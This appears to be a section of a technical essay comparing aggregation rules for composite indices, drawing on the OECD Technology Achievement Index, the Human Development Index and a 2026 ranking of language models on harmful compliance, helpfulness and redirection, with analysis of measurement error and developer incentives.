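### The Technology Achievement Index

The OECD handbook applies the method to the Technology Achievement Index of 2001, which combines eight indicators such as patents and years of schooling. Because there are too many combinations to try by hand, a program repeatedly draws one option for each choice at random and recomputes the ranks of 23 countries. It draws:

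- the normalization (min-max, z-scores or none)
- which indicator to leave out, if any
- the rule (an average, a geometric mean or a rule based on comparing countries in pairs)
- the method of setting weights
- which of 20 experts supplies the weights, for the two methods that need one

On average, a country ended up almost three places from its published rank. The next table splits up the variation in this average shift.

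| Choice | Share on its own | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation rule | 0.245 | 0.425 |
| Leaving out an indicator | 0.148 | 0.435 |
| Expert | 0.068 | 0.402 |
| Method of setting weights | 0.038 | 0.327 |
| Normalization | 0.000 | 0.008 |

Of the five factors, the rule explains the most variation on its own, but the separate effects of all five add up to only half of the total. The rest comes from interactions between them. The Netherlands, for example, ranked around 6th when experts divided a budget of points among the indicators and the program took a geometric mean. It ranked around 16th when experts compared the indicators in pairs and the program used the pairwise rule.

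With equal weights, South Korea ranks 5th by the average, 9th by the pairwise rule and 16th by the geometric mean. It had four times Finland's figure for patents but less than a fortieth of Finland's figure for the Internet, so its rank depends on how far the rule lets a high figure offset a low one. Countries at the top and bottom changed rank much less than those in the middle.

Normalization has almost no effect here because the program never averaged unscaled figures or changed the set of countries, the two cases in which scaling tends to change a ranking. The shares always depend on which options the analyst lists. For example, the program left out an indicator in eight runs out of nine, and this would probably have mattered less if it had done so in fewer runs.

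One can also object to treating the rule as uncertain at all. If a builder has decided that patents can't make up for a lack of Internet access, the plain average isn't a defensible alternative, and including it exaggerates the uncertainty. The OECD's statisticians partly accept this. In a second analysis, they assumed that everyone had agreed on an average, and the rankings became much more stable. The weighting method and the choice of expert then each accounted for about 20% of the variation. They conclude that a robust index is very unlikely if its builders disagree about the rule. It seems best to choose the rule first, based on the index's purpose, and then test the remaining choices.

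### Comparing means on the Human Development Index

In *A new class of composite indicators* (2024), Mariani, Ciommi and Recchioni looked for the exponent p whose power mean gives the least controversial ranking. They ranked 189 countries by their three Human Development Index (HDI) sub-scores for 2019, using every whole-number p from −5 to 5. For each p, they added up how far every country's rank was from its rank under each of the other exponents. The total was smallest at p = 0, the geometric mean, which UNDP uses for the HDI.

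This is weaker support for the geometric mean than it seems. When Mariani and colleagues repeated the comparison with p from −1 to 5, the smallest total was at p = 2, again the middle of the range. They say this is to be expected because a power mean rises steadily with p, but they still cite the result as a reason to recommend the geometric mean. They also call the geometric mean non-compensatory, which is wrong because it allows partial compensation.

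They propose a variation that multiplies each power mean by a penalty for uneven sub-scores. For p = 1, the result is

penalized mean = mean − variance / mean

where the variance is that of the case's own sub-scores. In the invented example, this gives B 0.650, C 0.649 and A 0.579, which is the same order as the harmonic mean. (For p = 1 this is an existing index by Mazziotta and Pareto, which Italy's statistical office uses.) The penalized rankings changed less with p than the ordinary ones did.

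But the penalized mean can fall when a model improves on one test. This is a serious fault, and it makes the index hard to defend to the model's developer. Suppose a model scores 0.90 on one test and 0.30 on each of the other three, which gives it a penalized mean of 0.30. If its best score rises to 1.00 and the others stay the same, its penalized mean falls to 0.28. Mariani and colleagues prove only that the index doesn't fall when every sub-score rises by the same amount.

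For most countries the choice of mean made little difference:

| Country | Harmonic | Geometric | Arithmetic | Penalized geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Qatar | 46 | 45 | 39 | 53 |
| Guinea-Bissau | 173 | 175 | 180 | 170 |
| Niger | 189 | 189 | 187 | 189 |

The choice of weights could matter far more. The benefit-of-the-doubt method gives each country the weights that suit it best, and Qatar ties for first place with nine other countries because the method puts all of its weight on income. Yet the rank correlation between the benefit-of-the-doubt and power-mean rankings is about 0.95. Individual cases can move a long way even when the correlation is high, as happened with the vision-language models in PRISM-VLM.

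The HDI's three sub-scores correlate with each other at 0.82 to 0.87, so most countries score at a similar level on all three, and the choice of rule matters less. Mariani and colleagues warn that the results could be quite different for sub-scores with negative or mixed correlations. Tests of refusal and over-refusal correlate negatively across language models, so we can't assume that an AI safety index would be as robust as the HDI.

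### A weighted score and a ceiling

Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, ranks language models both by a weighted average and by a gate, so we can compare the two on the same data. The study sent 84 prompts to each of ten models in July 2026 and had other language models judge the responses. The weighted score has four components:

- 45% for not giving harmful help
- 25% for helpfulness on harmless requests
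- 15% for redirection, meaning that the model refuses a harmful request and offers a safe alternative
- 15% for not refusing harmless requests

Harmful compliance is scored from 0 to 1. The score is 0 if the model refuses, and otherwise depends on how specific, usable and convincing the harmful help is. The first component is 1 minus this score.

The gated view sets a ceiling on harmful compliance and uses the average of helpfulness and redirection to rank the models that stay within it. With a ceiling of zero, Eslamimehr places the models that exceed it below the others, in order of safety.

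| Model | Harmful compliance | Helpfulness | Redirection | Weighted score | Rank, ceiling of 0.034 | Rank, ceiling of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.9975 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0.975 | 1.000 | 0.9938 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 0.964 | 1.000 | 0.9911 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0.903 | 1.000 | 0.9757 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 0.0119 | 0.931 | 0.888 | 0.9605 | 5 | 5 |
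| GPT-5.5 | 0.0333 | 1.000 | 0.629 | 0.9294 | 6 | 8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.0243 | 0.778 | 0.553 | 0.8664 | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.0208 | 0.736 | 0.443 | 0.8411 | 8 | 6 |

None of these models refused a harmless request, so the fourth component is the same for all of them. Harmful compliance hardly varies either, so it accounts for only 0.009 of the 0.156 gap between Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 nano, despite having the largest weight.

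With a ceiling of 0.034 or more, the gated ranking is the same as the weighted one. Eslamimehr takes this as a sign that the differences don't come from letting the components compensate for each other. But a ceiling that high excludes no model, so the comparison is between two averages. With a ceiling of zero, the top five stay the same, but GPT-5.5, which combines high helpfulness with the most harmful compliance, falls from sixth to last. Any ceiling below 0.0333 would also put it last.

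Eslamimehr ranked the models under 100,000 random sets of weights. Claude Haiku 4.5 came first in 60% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 40%, and these shares barely changed when the weight on harmful compliance had to be at least 0.40. No other model came first, and none could have, because for each of them, one of these two scores at least as well on every component and better on at least one. The same would be true under any other rule that rises with every sub-score.

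The two models differ on only two components. Claude Haiku 4.5 is ahead by 0.025 on helpfulness and behind by 0.017 on redirection, so it wins whenever the weight on helpfulness is more than about two thirds of the weight on redirection. If every set of weights is equally likely, that happens about 60% of the time. The 60% is therefore a share of the possible weights, not the probability that Haiku is the better model. Haiku's whole shortfall on redirection equals at most half the credit for a single response, so marking one response differently could change the 60% a lot. The simulation doesn't vary the marks or the rule, so it covers only part of what Saisana and colleagues proposed.

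Missing data limit both views. Only 449 of 1,588 attempted judgments succeeded, and they covered 375 of the 794 responses. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 have no weighted score because no judgment of their responses on chemical and biological risks succeeded. No person checked the judges' marks. None of the tested differences between the Claude or Gemini models and GPT-5 or GPT-5.5 was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

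The gaps are especially a problem for a ceiling of zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 30 judged responses and GPT-5 had 47, including those to harmless prompts. A model that gives harmful help 2% of the time would have about a 55% chance of giving none over 30 harmful requests, but only 39% over 47. Even giving none over 30 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%. The ceiling is sensible, but this study has too few judged responses to enforce it.

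### How rules pass on measurement error

Weights and rules are choices, but sub-scores also contain errors, and the rule determines how much of an error reaches the index. For small errors, we can multiply the error by what one more point adds to the index, using the earlier formula. Here is the effect on model A of an error of 0.05 in one sub-score:

| Rule | Error in scope (0.20) | Error in reasoning (0.90) |
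|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| Geometric mean | 0.0375 | 0.008 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.070 | 0.003 |
| Minimum | 0.050 | 0 |

These figures are approximate, and errors in opposite directions don't quite cancel out. If A's scope score drops to 0.15, its geometric mean falls by 0.042, but if the score rises to 0.25, the mean rises by only 0.034. Under a gate, an error matters only near the cut-off, where it can change the index by the full capability score.

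Sub-scores usually contain some error, and the geometric and harmonic means amplify it mainly for models with uneven scores. Suppose the errors in the four sub-scores are independent, each with a standard error of 0.05, as for a score of 0.20 on 64 tasks. The arithmetic mean then has a standard error of 0.025, because errors on different tests partly cancel out. For model A, the geometric mean has a standard error of 0.040 and the harmonic mean 0.070. For model B, whose scores are equal, all three means have a standard error of 0.025.

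The minimum has a different problem, which is that it scores balanced models too low. If B's true score is 0.65 on all four tests, its measured scores will still differ by chance, and the lowest will be about 0.60 on average. The minimum is therefore biased downwards by about 0.05, and the bias grows with the number of tests. Worst-case scoring in the Systemic Risk Index has the same bias.

A small error can still reverse a close ranking by the arithmetic mean. A leads C by 0.0125. If every sub-score has a standard error of 0.05, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.035. Even if A's true average were 0.0125 higher, C would come out ahead in about 36% of repeated tests.

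An evaluator can reduce the error by giving a larger share of the tasks to the tests that the rule is most sensitive to. Suppose the budget covers 400 tasks and the index is a geometric mean. With 100 tasks on each test, A's index has a standard error of 0.032. The best split, about 253 tasks on scope, 63 on refusing misuse and 42 each on reasoning and coding, lowers it to 0.024. An equal split would need more than 700 tasks to do as well. This assumes that all tasks cost the same and that a pilot test has shown roughly where A is weak. Other models would need a different split.

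### What each rule rewards

The same arithmetic describes a developer's incentives, because a real improvement in a score changes the index exactly as much as an error of the same size. Under the average, A's developer gains as much from a point on scope as from a point on reasoning. Under the geometric mean, the point on scope is worth 4.5 times as much, and under the harmonic mean about 20 times as much.

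The developer's choice also depends on how much work each improvement takes. If raising scope by a point takes five times as much work as raising reasoning by a point, a developer who wants the highest index will work on reasoning under the geometric mean and on scope under the harmonic mean. The incentive to raise scope also weakens as the model's scope score rises. Once A reaches 0.40 on scope, another point of scope raises the geometric mean only as much as 2.25 points of reasoning would.

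The same rule also rewards different work on different models. C is weak at reasoning, so an extra point on reasoning raises its geometric mean by 0.33, while an extra point on scope raises it by 0.20. A builder who wants every developer to put permissions first needs to give scope a larger weight or add a gate.

A gate rewards only the last step up to the cut-off. A developer far below the cut-off may decide that improving isn't worth the effort, and one just above it has no reason to improve further. A graded gate would spread the reward over a range of scores.

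Mariani and colleagues suggest choosing a negative p to favour improving the weakest sub-scores and a positive p to favour improving the strongest. This is right for percentage improvements, because with equal weights, raising any sub-score by 1% of its value raises the geometric mean (p = 0) by the same amount. For improvements measured in points, the dividing line is p = 1, and every power mean below it favours the weakest sub-score. Test scores usually come in points, so p = 1 is probably the more useful line for an AI index, although p = 0 suits a developer whose cost per extra point rises in proportion to the score.

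A rule that rewards real improvement on a test also rewards training on that test. Under the geometric mean, one point on the scope test raises A's index as much as 4.5 points on reasoning, even if A's developer gained that point by teaching the model to recognize the test. A rule that penalizes weakness therefore needs its best-protected test items where models are weakest, such as items the evaluator keeps private and replaces regularly.

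The arithmetic shows what each rule rewards, but not whether people respond to these incentives. Côte d'Ivoire's effort to pass the Millennium Challenge Corporation's scorecard is evidence that a government will work towards a published pass mark. Testing whether it concentrated on the indicators closest to their cut-offs, as the arithmetic predicts, would require comparing its progress on those indicators with its progress on the rest. Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many tests an AI developer would need to train on to come first, but this calculation doesn't show how often developers do so.

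A published cut-off would make it easier to study whether developers train for the test. If developers aim at the cut-off, unusually many released models should score just above it and unusually few just below. An evaluator could retest the models just above it on new items. If their scores fell below the cut-off, the developers had probably trained for the test, while stable scores would suggest that the models had really improved. Some fall is likely anyway, because some of the models that barely passed will have been lucky, so the evaluator should also retest models that scored just below the cut-off and compare the two groups.
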